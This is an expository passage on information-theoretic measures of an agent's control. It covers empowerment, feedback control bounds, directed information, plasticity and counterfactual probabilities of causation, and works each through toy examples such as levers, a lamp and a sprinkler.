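| 1 | 0.464 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 |

The probability of "down" falls because a lit lamp could follow either position, which makes the results of "down" harder to recognise. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) presents each pass of the algorithm in two halves. One half calculates, from each outcome, how likely each action is to have caused it. The other half shifts probability towards the actions that are easiest to identify from their outcomes. If every action starts with some probability, the algorithm approaches the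 true capacity, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N after N passes. An action that starts at 0 stays there, because each pass updates probabilities by multiplying them.

The problem is concave, meaning it has no lesser peaks where the algorithm could get stuck. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also notes that one can solve it for each state separately, without knowing the values of neighbouring states. The main difficulty is the number of action sequences. An agent with five actions has nearly ten million sequences of length ten, and in the version Jung and colleagues use, the work in each pass grows with the square of that number.

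At the limit in the table, d(a) is 0.322 bits for both positions of the sticky lever. In general, every action with a nonzero final probability has a d(a) equal to the capacity, and no other action has a higher one. This allows a geometric description of empowerment, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves for agents that can react as they go. Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know what the agent will do chooses the forecast that makes their largest possible error, measured by relative entropy, as small as possible. That error equals the agent's empowerment. For the sticky lever, the best forecast is an 80% chance that the lamp is on, and its error is 0.322 bits for either position. The paper describes this quantity as a radius, the distance from the best forecast to the most extreme futures that the agent can bring about.

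### The levers, the lawn and the state of the world

Either position of the unreliable lever leaves the same uncertainty about the lamp, h₂((1 − q)/2), where h₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The agent can therefore only increase the mutual information by making the lamp's overall state as uncertain as possible. Using both positions equally often brings that uncertainty to 1 bit, so the empowerment is

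E = 1 − h₂((1 − q)/2).

Empowerment is 1, 0.19 and 0 bits at q = 1, 0.5 and 0. These values equal the information flow when a fair coin sets the lever, but unlike information flow, they don't change with the agent's habits. Someone who puts the lever up on 90% of trials, or never touches it, still has an empowerment of 0.19 bits at q = 0.5. In communication theory, this means that a person using the lamp to send a message reliably would need at least 5.3 trials per bit.

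The scrambled lever has an empowerment of 0 for an agent who doesn't know how the hidden coin landed. If we calculate empowerment separately for each state of the coin, as the definition of E(r) allows, it is 1 bit whether the coin landed heads or tails.

Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of empowerment. State-dependent empowerment is the value in one state. Average state-dependent empowerment is the mean of these values, weighted by how often each state occurs, and applies to an agent that knows which state it is in. Context-free empowerment is for an agent that knows nothing about the current state. It is calculated by averaging the outcome probabilities over all the states and then finding the capacity.

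Mr Jones's lawn shows how far these can differ. On a dry day, the sprinkler alone determines whether the grass is green, so its empowerment is 1 bit. On a rainy day, the grass is green anyway, so its empowerment is 0. Since 70% of days are dry, the average is 0.7 bits. Someone who had to choose without seeing the weather would have a context-free empowerment of 0.50 bits, achieved by leaving the sprinkler off on 42% of days.

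| System | Context-free empowerment (bits) | Average over hidden states (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable lever, q = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable lever, q = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Unreliable lever, q = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled lever | 0 | 1 |
| Mr Jones's sprinkler | 0.50 | 0.7 |

The average is never lower than the context-free value, because mixing several states together can only make the effects of the actions harder to tell apart. An agent with partial knowledge has a value between the two. If a friend reports how the scrambled lever's coin landed and is right 75% of the time, the lever's empowerment is 0.19 bits, the same as the unreliable lever's at q = 0.5.

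Only some knowledge of the hidden state raises empowerment. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the least information about the world that brings empowerment up to the full average. For the unreliable lever, this information is whether the lamp follows the lever on this trial. Also knowing how the coin landed would add nothing, because the coin affects the lamp only on trials when the lever doesn't work.

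### Continuous actions and noise

A slider that sets a lamp's brightness to any value between 0 and 1 has infinitely many positions. If the brightness followed the slider exactly and a sensor could read it exactly, the slider's empowerment would be infinite, because a single real number can hold unlimited information. Real systems always have some noise, but many simulations don't. Jung and colleagues point out that in a noiseless continuous simulation, every action usually leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. They therefore add a little random noise, which can represent the limited precision of the agent's sensors or motors.

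In the simplest case the reading is S = A + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with variance N. The agent also needs a limit on how large its actions can be, or it could space them so far apart that the noise wouldn't matter. The usual limit is on power, the average of A², which must not exceed P. A Gaussian variable with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe v), the most that any variable with that variance can have. The agent's best choice is therefore to make its own actions Gaussian too, so that the reading has variance P + N. Once we know the action, only the noise is left, with variance N. Subtracting one entropy from the other gives

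E = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

If the signal has 3 times the variance of the noise, the empowerment is 1 bit. At 15 times the noise variance, it is 2 bits, so the slider carries as much information as a noiseless dial with four positions. At 63 times, it is 3 bits. Each further bit requires about four times as much power, or twice the range of movement.

Many agents can move in several directions at once. If the readings depend on the actions through a matrix plus noise, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the system into separate channels that don't interfere with each other. Let σᵢ be the factor by which channel i multiplies an action, and let the noise in each channel have variance 1. Then

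E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ),

where the powers Pᵢ may add up to at most P. (Salge and colleagues print σᵢ without the square, but doubling an action's size multiplies its power by four, so the square belongs there.)

The best way to divide the power is called water-filling. For example, suppose a boat on choppy water has propellers that multiply power by 4 when pushing it forwards or backwards, and by 1 when pushing it sideways. The first 0.75 units of power should all go into forward and backward movement, where extra power adds more information. After that, a little more power adds the same amount in either direction, so the boat should use both. With 3 units in total, the best division is 1.875 forwards and backwards and 1.125 sideways, which gives 2.09 bits. Putting all 3 units into forward and backward movement would give only 1.85 bits.

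How much power an agent has can therefore affect which of two situations gives it more empowerment. Suppose one boat multiplies power by 4 forwards and backwards but can't move sideways, while another multiplies it by 2 forwards, backwards and sideways.

| Total power | One strong direction (bits) | Two weaker directions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 2.32 |

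Salge and colleagues report such a reversal in a simulated pendulum, and conclude that behaviour based on empowerment is sensitive to the power limit. They chose this kind of limit because it makes the problem solvable. Robot motors more often have a fixed maximum and minimum, and in 2013 they knew of no way to calculate the capacity directly under such limits for several directions with correlated noise. The method also assumes that readings change roughly linearly with actions, which fails when an agent suddenly gains a new ability, such as reaching an object it can push.

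In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, a linear system is controllable if its inputs can bring it to any state. Engineers test this by counting the independent directions in which the inputs can move the system, so the result is yes or no, or at most a whole number of directions. By this test, a boat that multiplies sideways power by 1 and a boat that multiplies it by a millionth both have two controllable directions, but the second has much less empowerment because waves would drown out its sideways movements. Empowerment also depends on whether the sensors reveal the state, which control theory treats separately as observability, because a movement that the agent can't detect adds nothing to its empowerment.

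### Influence that the agent never uses

Channel capacity includes influence the agent never uses. Anyone who wants to measure the influence an agent actually exerts, as Janzing and colleagues do, can object to this. For example, a caretaker with the key to a building's main power switch has at least 1 bit of empowerment over its lights, even if he never touches the switch.

Klyubin and colleagues made this distinction from the start. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* describes empowerment as an agent's potential to change the world, "how much the agent could do in principle", and says that this generally differs from the change the agent actually makes. Potential is the right quantity for their purpose, because an animal deciding whether to enter a dead end needs to know what it could do there, and its past actions may be no guide. Measuring empowerment would not help identify who caused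 a particular past event, such as who turned off the lights last night.

For influence in use, Ji and colleagues have a separate measure, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy that the agent actually follows, with no maximisation. They trace the distinction to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who called it actualised empowerment. Their example is a hiker. Standing on a summit with trails leading down on every side gives the hiker high potential empowerment, while setting off down different trails on different occasions gives high effective empowerment. (Their own formulas use policies that react to what happens, and states at a random future time, in place of fixed sequences.)

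In any given state, effective empowerment can't exceed the capacity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls effective empowerment "on-policy empowerment" and uses it as a lower bound on the capacity. An ordinary switch has a capacity of 1 bit. Someone who puts it up 90% of the time has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits, and the caretaker, who never touches his switch, has 0.

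An agent with low effective empowerment may still be controlling its environment. Mr Jones, whose grass is always green, has an effective empowerment of 0 because he uses all the control he has to keep the grass in one state, which leaves no variation to measure. To raise his effective empowerment to 1 bit on dry days, he would have to leave the sprinkler off on half of them, chosen at random, and let the grass turn brown.

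For the same reason, the action probabilities that reach the capacity do not prescribe how the agent should behave. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses them only for the agent's internal planning, and the agent acts on a separate policy that takes it to states where its empowerment is high. An agent with such a policy would climb to the hiker's summit and stay there. Leibfried and colleagues discuss both acting on the capacity-reaching probabilities and seeking states of high empowerment, and stress that the two can lead to different actions.

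Even if empowerment is only a potential, it remains unclear what an agent "could" do. Salge and colleagues calculate it by assuming that the agent's controller is free to choose any action, whatever its usual strategy. This assumption is reasonable for a caretaker who could change his mind, but less clearly so for a thermostat, whose wiring will never turn the heater on in a hot room. The thermostat's empowerment there is still 1 bit if the heater would make a measurable difference. Excluding the unavailable action would reduce this to 0, but then someone has to decide which actions are available in each state.

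A similar problem arises when an agent doesn't know what its actions do. Suppose a panel has 100 buttons, and only one of them turns on a lamp while the rest leave it off. The panel's empowerment is 1 bit, and a person who knows which button works can use all of it. A stranger who presses buttons at random has only 0.08 bits, the value in Jung and colleagues' example with equal probabilities. That figure accurately describes the stranger's influence until they find the right button, though it describes the panel poorly.

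## How observation and feedback change an agent's control

A person who can't see the scrambled lever's hidden coin has no control over the lamp. If they can look at the coin before moving the lever, they can put the lamp in either state every time. Their control rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the lever, lamp and wiring haven't changed.

Engineers call it open-loop control when an agent acts without looking, and closed-loop or feedback control when it acts on what a sensor shows. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, use a device equivalent to the scrambled lever as their running example. They call it perfectly controllable because, however the coin landed, one lever position turns the lamp on and the other turns it off. But a person also needs to observe the coin to know which position will produce the lamp state they want.

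### What a bit of information is worth

Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the action. A controller that can hold a system in one state makes X′ predictable, so the drop in entropy from X to X′ is one measure of its success. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, described the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, though not the whole of it. They proved that

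ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction that a controller with a sensor achieves, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction that a controller without a sensor could achieve. I(X;C) is the information about the system that the controller has gathered and that its action reflects. ΔH_closed can exceed ΔH_open by at most one bit for each bit of this information.

For the scrambled lever, let X be the state the lamp would have with the lever up. Putting the lever down reverses that state, so the lamp's state has 1 bit of uncertainty in either position, and ΔH_open is 0. Someone who sees the coin gains 1 bit of information and can set the lever so that the lamp is always on, which reduces the entropy by exactly 1 bit.

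Mr Jones, by contrast, can remove the uncertainty about his grass without looking at the sky, by leaving the sprinkler on all the time. Looking saves water but can't make the grass any more reliably green. Touchette and Lloyd show more generally that an action that sends several starting states to the same final state can remove uncertainty without using any information.

Their 2004 proof treats a controller with a sensor as a collection of blind controllers, one for each action:

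1. When the controller chooses action c, its reading has already narrowed down the state of the system. The remaining uncertainty is H(X|c).
2. It then applies one fixed action, as a blind controller would, so it can remove at most ΔH_open. This gives H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.
3. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
4. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
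5. The total reduction, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open. The first two terms are I(X;C).

In step 2, ΔH_open must be the largest blind reduction in uncertainty from any starting distribution, not just the system's actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups. Button A moves it from cup 2 to cup 1 and otherwise leaves it in place. Button B moves it from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, and from cup 2 to cup 4. Pressing either button blindly reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. Someone who knows only whether the ball is in the first two cups has 1 bit of information, but can always get the ball into cup 1, which reduces the uncertainty by 2 bits. That is more than the 0.5 bits from a blind press plus the 1 bit of information. The bound still holds because ΔH_open is at least 1 bit, the reduction from pressing A blindly when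 the ball is equally likely to be in cup 1 or 2.

A controller can reduce uncertainty by less than the bound allows, or even increase it. The friend's reports about the scrambled lever's coin are right 75% of the time. If the coin is fair, a person who trusts the friend gets the lamp on 75% of the time, and the entropy falls by 0.19 bits, which is all the information in the report. If the coin is biased so that "up" works on 90% of trials, the report carries only 0.07 bits. Following it still succeeds 75% of the time, but leaving the lever up would succeed 90% of the time. Following the report therefore raises the uncertainty about the lamp from 0.47 to 0.81 bits.

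Trusting a sensor too much also wastes information when the variables are continuous. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures how far a system is from its target and corrects by the full measured distance. If the system's variance is 3 times that of the sensor noise, each reading carries 1 bit of information about the system. This correction reduces the system's entropy by only 0.79 bits, because it adds all the sensor noise to the system. Correcting by three quarters of the measured distance reduces it by the full 1 bit.

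In a chaotic system, every available action can increase the uncertainty about the system's state, since small differences between states grow at each step. To keep the uncertainty from rising, a controller must gather at least as many bits per step as this growth adds. Touchette and Lloyd simulated such a system, the logistic map, with a controller that made small adjustments whenever the state came near a target of about 0.74. The controller held the system there from step 50 to step 150, and the chaotic oscillations returned as soon as the controller was switched off.

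*Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that when a controller acts over many steps, only new information reduces entropy further, so a series of correlated measurements achieves at most as much as the same number of independent ones. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to general convex costs. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a related limit in living cells, where the number of signalling events restricts how well a cell can control fluctuations in its numbers of molecules.

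### Directed information

The Touchette–Lloyd bound applies to a single action. When actions and observations alternate, the mutual information between the two sequences can overstate or understate the agent's control.

The mutual information between an agent's actions and the states of its environment can overstate the agent's control when the agent responds to what it observes. Suppose a fair coin sets a lamp on or off at each step, and a person presses a disconnected button whenever the lamp was on at the previous step. Over two steps, the person's second action matches the lamp's first state, so the action and state sequences share 1 bit, even though the button has no effect on the lamp.

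The information shared between the lever and the lamp can also be too low a measure of control. Suppose a woman who can see the scrambled lever's coin tosses a second coin to decide whether she wants the lamp on, then sets the lever accordingly. She always gets what she wants. But the lever is up half the time whether the lamp ends up on or off, so the two share no information.

Massey's directed information, which he introduced in 1990, corrects both errors. For actions A₁ to Aₙ, each followed by an observation, it is

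I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce the uncertainty about the next observation, given all the earlier observations. Later actions don't appear in it, so merely copying the lamp adds nothing, and the directed information from the disconnected button to the lamp is 0. For the woman with the scrambled lever, the hidden coin is an earlier observation. Once we know how it landed, we can work out the lamp's state from the lever's position, so the directed information is 1 bit.

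Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to later actions equals the mutual information between the two sequences. With the disconnected button, the first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports a seminar where the neuroscientist Michael DeWeese asked the speaker, David Abel, whether the noise had to be the same in both directions. Abel replied that his main result, which builds on this conservation law, probably did not require it.

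Feedback also breaks a standard rule of communication theory, that a message can affect a channel's output only through its input, so once we know the input, the message tells us nothing more about the output. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give a counterexample in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person silently guesses how a coin will land, watches it land, and then presses one button if the guess was right and another if it was wrong. The guess alone gives no information about the coin, but anyone who knows both the guess and the button pressed can work out how the coin landed. Even with feedback, the information the message gives about the outputs can't exceed the directed information from actions to outputs.

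### Closed-loop empowerment

To define empowerment for an agent that can react as it goes, Capdepuy replaced mutual information with directed information:

E_closed = max I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all policies, including those that respond to observations. Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy gave an example in which feedback increases empowerment, but that most calculations up to 2013 had used the open-loop version.

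For example, suppose a panel has ten buttons, and at each step an indicator above one of them shows that it is live. Pressing the live button turns a lamp on, and pressing any other leaves it off. If the agent can't see the indicator, the best it can do is press all the buttons equally often, which turns the lamp on a tenth of the time and gives 0.47 bits per step. If it can see the indicator, it can press the live button half the time and another button otherwise, which gives 1 bit per step.

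With the scrambled lever, the same calculation gives 1 bit whether or not the agent looks at the coin. The calculation at the start of this section rose from 0 to 1 bit because it counted only the lamp as output. Directed information also includes the coin in the record, and someone who reads the record can work out the lever's effect even if the agent couldn't predict it. Closed-loop empowerment therefore exceeds the open-loop value of the same record only if the best mix of actions depends on what the agent sees.

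Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop form with the whole series of states as the output. They point out that its value is never lower than the open-loop value, because a fixed sequence of actions is also a policy. Over T steps, it can't exceed T times the logarithm of the number of actions. In a deterministic world, reacting gives no advantage, because the agent could have predicted everything it sees. Their version follows the general idea of process empowerment, a measure that takes feedback into account, which Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) introduced in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*.

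### Plasticity

The conservation law also includes the directed information from observations to actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this quantity plasticity. It measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. The word comes from neuroscience, where it usually refers to changes in the connections between nerve cells, but their definition concerns only behaviour. They note that one could instead measure how observations influence an agent's policy or memory.

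An agent has plasticity if, at some step, its observations make its next action easier to predict than its own past actions do. A deterministic agent can have plasticity, since it may respond to random events by a fixed rule. An agent that always does the same thing, or follows a clock, has none. Mr Jones's plasticity was 0 when he ran his sprinkler at six every evening, whatever the weather, and 0.88 bits a day when he watered only on dry days.

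Abel and colleagues also wanted to measure plasticity over any period, such as the influence of a learner's first week on its behaviour in the third. Massey's definition requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. Their generalised directed information removes this restriction. If each observation comes before the action with the same number, the influence of observations a to b on actions c to d is

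I(O_a…O_b → A_c…A_d) = Σ I(O_a…O_min(b,i) ; A_i | O₁…O_a₋₁, A₁…A_i₋₁),

where the sum runs from i = max(a, c) to d. The difference from Massey's formula is that it also treats the observations before the chosen period as known. Otherwise, an early event that determined both a later observation and a later action would look like influence of one on the other. They prove that a conservation law still holds: the two directions add up to the mutual information between the chosen actions and observations, given everything earlier in both sequences.

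The scrambled lever shows how plasticity and empowerment relate to success. In this table, each person acts once per trial, the coin and the lamp are the observations, and effective empowerment is the directed information from the lever to the lamp under the person's policy.

| Person | Plasticity (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Gets the lamp state they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the coin, always wants the lamp on | 1 | 0 | 100% |
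| Sees the coin, wants on or off at random | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Can't see the coin, wants on or off at random and moves the lever at random | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Never moves the lever, always wants the lamp on | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The coin determines the first person's action, so the lamp cannot reflect a free choice. The second person looks at the coin just as carefully, but her wishes are random, which hides the coin's effect on her actions. Her measured values are the same as those of the third person, who succeeds only by luck. Telling these two apart requires comparing the lamp with what each of them wanted.

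### The mirror result and the poker game

Abel and colleagues define both the agent and its environment as rules that turn a history into the next symbol. The definitions are symmetric, so an environment can have plasticity and empowerment too. For any particular agent and environment, the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment are by definition the same directed information, as are the agent's empowerment and the environment's plasticity. So if an environment doesn't respond to what agents do, every agent in it has an empowerment of 0.

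Their example is a poker game between Alice and Bob in which each player's actions are the other's observations. Alice's empowerment is therefore Bob's plasticity. They add that a player with more chips has more empowerment because she can place more bets, and that giving Alice more chips also raises how plastic Bob can be.

This reasoning switches between what the players do and what they could do. If Alice bets the minimum on every hand, or Bob ignores her bets, her effective empowerment is 0 no matter how many chips she has. The example also leaves out the cards. A card that both players can see might lead both to bet high, and a record of the bets alone would make it look as if one player had influenced the other.

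The mirror result holds for a fixed agent and environment, but not for maxima that hold different things constant. Abel and colleagues define an agent's potential plasticity as its highest plasticity over a set of environments. Someone who always copies the lamp has high potential plasticity, but if the lamp never changes, the person's actual plasticity is 0, and so is the lamp's empowerment over the person.

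### The limit on the sum

By the conservation law, effective empowerment and plasticity add up to a mutual information, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. If the actions cover steps a to b and the observations cover steps c to d, then

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min{ (b − a + 1) log₂|A|, (d − c + 1) log₂|O| },

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. Abel and colleagues print b − a and d − c without the + 1, although their periods include both end points. For a single step, their formula gives a limit of 0, but one move of an ordinary switch already has 1 bit of empowerment. This looks like a slip in counting, and the argument works once it is corrected.

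In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a post about the paper, Abel summarises the tension: "an agent that fully controls its world cannot also be surprised by it." The inequality sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that plasticity strictly determines the achievable levels of empowerment. The person who never moves the scrambled lever has zero empowerment and zero plasticity, and could increase either without reducing the other.

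The limit also applies only when both quantities are measured over the same actions and observations. An agent can respond closely to its environment for a hundred steps and then steer it for the next hundred, with high plasticity in the first period and high empowerment in the second. The limit does not apply to potential values either. The person who copies the lamp has the highest possible plasticity in some environments, and anyone standing at a working switch has the highest possible empowerment, so the same person can have both.

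### The mouse and the lights

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of n + 1 rooms, each with a lever and a light. The mouse sees only the light in its own room. In room i, pulling the lever changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a fair coin sets it. They say the mouse has no control in the first room and full control in the last, but gets the most new information in the first.

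On the rules as printed, the last room doesn't give full control. If the mouse doesn't pull, the coin sets the light there too. Suppose the light is on. A pull always turns it off, but waiting keeps it on only half the time. This is the sticky lever again, with an empowerment of 0.32 bits. (The paper mentions only pulling and moving to the next room. If the mouse can't wait, it can stay only by pulling every time, and the light simply alternates.)

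Feedback helps the mouse here. If the light is on and the mouse wants it off after two steps, any fixed sequence of actions succeeds at most half the time, but a mouse that waits, looks, and pulls only if the light is still on succeeds 75% of the time.

The example is correct if we add the rule that, when the lever works, not pulling it leaves the light as it is. Each room then has the same empowerment as the unreliable lever with q = i/n.

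| Probability that a pull works | Printed rules (bits per step) | Repaired rules (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first room) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 1 (last room) | 0.32 | 1 |

With the repaired rules, the example shows the tension Abel and colleagues intended. If the mouse pulls half the time at random, the light has 1 bit of uncertainty at each step. In the middle room, the mouse's action accounts for 0.19 bits of it, and the other 0.81 bits are new information to the mouse. In the last room, the light gives the mouse no new information. New information makes plasticity possible but doesn't guarantee it. A mouse that sleeps in the first room sees a new random light whenever it wakes, but its plasticity is 0 if the light never affects what it does.

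### Learning in a deterministic world

In a deterministic environment, every agent's plasticity is 0. The agent's past actions already determine everything it has observed, so its observations can't help anyone predict its next action.

Strangely, this means an agent can learn from what it observes and still have a plasticity of 0. Suppose a stranger faces the panel on which one button in a hundred turns on a lamp. She tries the buttons in order and, when the lamp comes on, keeps pressing the one that worked. If the working button is number 37, she always presses 1 to 37 and then keeps pressing 37. Her plasticity is 0, even though she stopped searching because of what she saw.

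Her plasticity stays at 0 even if the set of environments includes all hundred possible panels, because the definition takes the highest value in any one environment and each panel gives 0. If a hidden random draw selects the working button within a single environment, her plasticity over a hundred presses is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. She behaves the same way in both cases, and the only difference is whether we model the working button as fixed or random within an environment.

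Abel and colleagues accept the result for deterministic environments, on the grounds that such an environment gives the agent no alternatives to react to. They suggest that a measure based on the agent's memory would avoid this result. An agent that can remember only five observations may find a deterministic world unpredictable because it has forgotten some of what led to the present.

They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. If they mean effective values, this definition excludes the stranger at a fixed panel, who has no plasticity, and Mr Jones on his well-kept lawn, who has no effective empowerment. If they mean potential values, it includes both, along with any thermostat that responds to a room's temperature and can change it.

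## Counterfactual measures: would the outcome have been different?

Someone puts the unreliable lever up, and the lamp comes on. At q = 0.5, "up" lights the lamp on 75% of trials and "down" on 25%. These rates give the lever's average effect over many trials, but they don't show whether the lever made the difference this time, because the coin may have lit the lamp anyway. Counterfactual dependence holds in a single case if the outcome would have been different had the agent acted otherwise.

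An average effect can differ from the effect in every single case. Mr Jones's sprinkler has an average effect of 0.7, but its effect is 1 on every dry day and 0 on every rainy day. The scrambled lever has an average effect of 0, even though the lamp depends on it on every trial.

### Computing a counterfactual

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual by a procedure with three steps: abduction, action and prediction. For the lever that was up when the lamp came on, they work as follows:

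1. **Abduction.** Infer the hidden causes from what happened. Before the trial, the lamp had a probability of 0.5 of following the lever, 0.25 of being on regardless and 0.25 of being off regardless. The lit lamp rules out the last possibility. Rescaling the other two gives 2/3 and 1/3.
2. **Action.** Put the lever down in the model, and leave the hidden causes as they were.
3. **Prediction.** Work out the lamp's state again. It would have been off with probability 2/3.

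Leaving out the first step gives a prediction for a new trial, in which "down" leaves the lamp off with probability 0.75. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) applies the same distinction to programs that predict video of traffic. Given only the past and a different action by the driver, such a program predicts one way the scene might continue, whereas a counterfactual has to describe the scene that actually occurred, with the other road users moving as they did.

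According to *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, abduction takes the most computing because it works backwards from outcomes to causes. Independent causes can also become linked once the outcome is known. For example, if the lamp is lit and the lever wasn't working, the coin must have landed "on".

### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use three quantities that Pearl had defined earlier. For a lever and a lamp, they are:

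- the probability of necessity, PN = P(off if down | up, on), the chance that a lamp that came on with the lever up would have been off with it down
- the probability of sufficiency, PS = P(on if up | down, off), the chance that a lamp that was off with the lever down would have come on with it up
- the probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(on if up, and off if down), the chance that the lamp would follow the lever both ways

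The calculation above gave PN for the unreliable lever. PNS uses no evidence from the trial, so it is the proportion of trials on which the lamp would follow the lever whichever way it was set, which is 0.5. The lamp matches the lever more often than that, on 75% of trials, because the coin produces some matches by luck.

For the scrambled lever, PN is 1. If the lever is up and the lamp is on, the hidden coin must have made "up" mean on, so "down" would have turned the lamp off. But PNS is only 0.5, because on half of the trials "up" turns the lamp off and "down" turns it on. To find how often the lamp depends on the lever in either direction, we have to count those trials too.

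| Lever | Average effect | PNS | PN and PS | Trials on which the lamp depends on the lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, q = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Unreliable, q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Unreliable, q = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Scrambled | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |

The last column matches the levers' arrow strengths in bits when a fair coin sets the lever.

### What experiments leave open

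All these values come from knowing how the levers work. Someone who can only set a lever at random and watch the lamp has to make do with a range. Tian and Pearl show that experiments alone imply

max[0, P(on | do(up)) − P(on | do(down))] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(on | do(up)), P(off | do(down))].

For the unreliable lever at q = 0.5, PNS therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and its true value is 0.5. A scrambled lever with a biased coin, so that "up" means on in 75% of trials, would produce the same experimental results, but its PNS would be 0.75 and its lamp would depend on the lever in every trial.

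The ordinary scrambled lever and the disconnected lever share a range of 0 to 0.5 and are at opposite ends of it. Their shared range for PN is 0 to 1, so the experiment provides no information about PN.

More trials would not help, because each trial shows the lamp with the lever in only one position. Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, explain the problem by counting equations. The four possible relations between lever and lamp occur in unknown proportions. These must add up to 1, and an experiment supplies two more equations, one for each lever position, giving three equations for four unknowns.

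They also show that quantum physics could supply the missing equation. If the lever and lamp were quantum systems, an experimenter could put the lever in a superposition of both positions and then measure the two jointly. By their formula, one result would occur half the time with the scrambled lever and a quarter of the time with the disconnected one. If the lever has more than two positions, even this method can leave some counterfactuals unsettled.

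### Assumptions and extra evidence

With ordinary levers, the usual way to get a single value for PNS is to assume monotonicity, which here means that putting the lever up never turns off a lamp that would have been on with the lever down. PNS then equals the average effect. This gives the correct value of 0.5 for the unreliable lever, where the assumption is true, but would give 0 instead of 0.5 for the scrambled lever, where it is false. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) relies on either monotonicity or a conditional independence assumption to estimate PN and PS, and warns that both may fail in practice.

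If monotonicity holds and no common cause affects both action and outcome, PN is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the outcome's probability with the action divided by its probability without it. A relative risk above 2 therefore makes PN greater than one half. This is true even without monotonicity, as long as there is no common cause, because the formula still gives a lower bound on PN. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible.

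Records of what people chose for themselves can reveal more than an experiment does. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over Mr A, who died after choosing to take a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it. Among patients who made their own choice, half took the drug. In that group, 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users.

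The relative-risk formula gives a PN of only 0.125 from the trial alone, but the two sets of figures together give a PN of exactly 1. The trial shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. The non-users who died already make up 1.4% of all patients, so none of the users would have died without it. The drug therefore killed every user who died, including Mr A.

The same method works for the scrambled lever if someone who can see the coin always turns the lamp on. Her lamp is lit on every trial, but it would be lit on only half of them if she always left the lever down. Combined with the experiment, her record gives a PNS of exactly 0.5 and a PN of 1. It also refutes monotonicity, because if monotonicity held, nobody could light the lamp more often than by always leaving the lever up. Her choices carry information about the coin that random choices would not.

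Measuring hidden causes can also narrow the range, as *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows for variables recorded alongside the action and the outcome. Recording the scrambled lever's coin narrows its PNS to exactly 0.5, where before it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. For the unreliable lever, recording only whether it was working leaves the range at 0.5 to 0.75, because when it isn't working, the lamp is on half the time in either position, as with a scrambled lever. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the causal structure to tighten such bounds.

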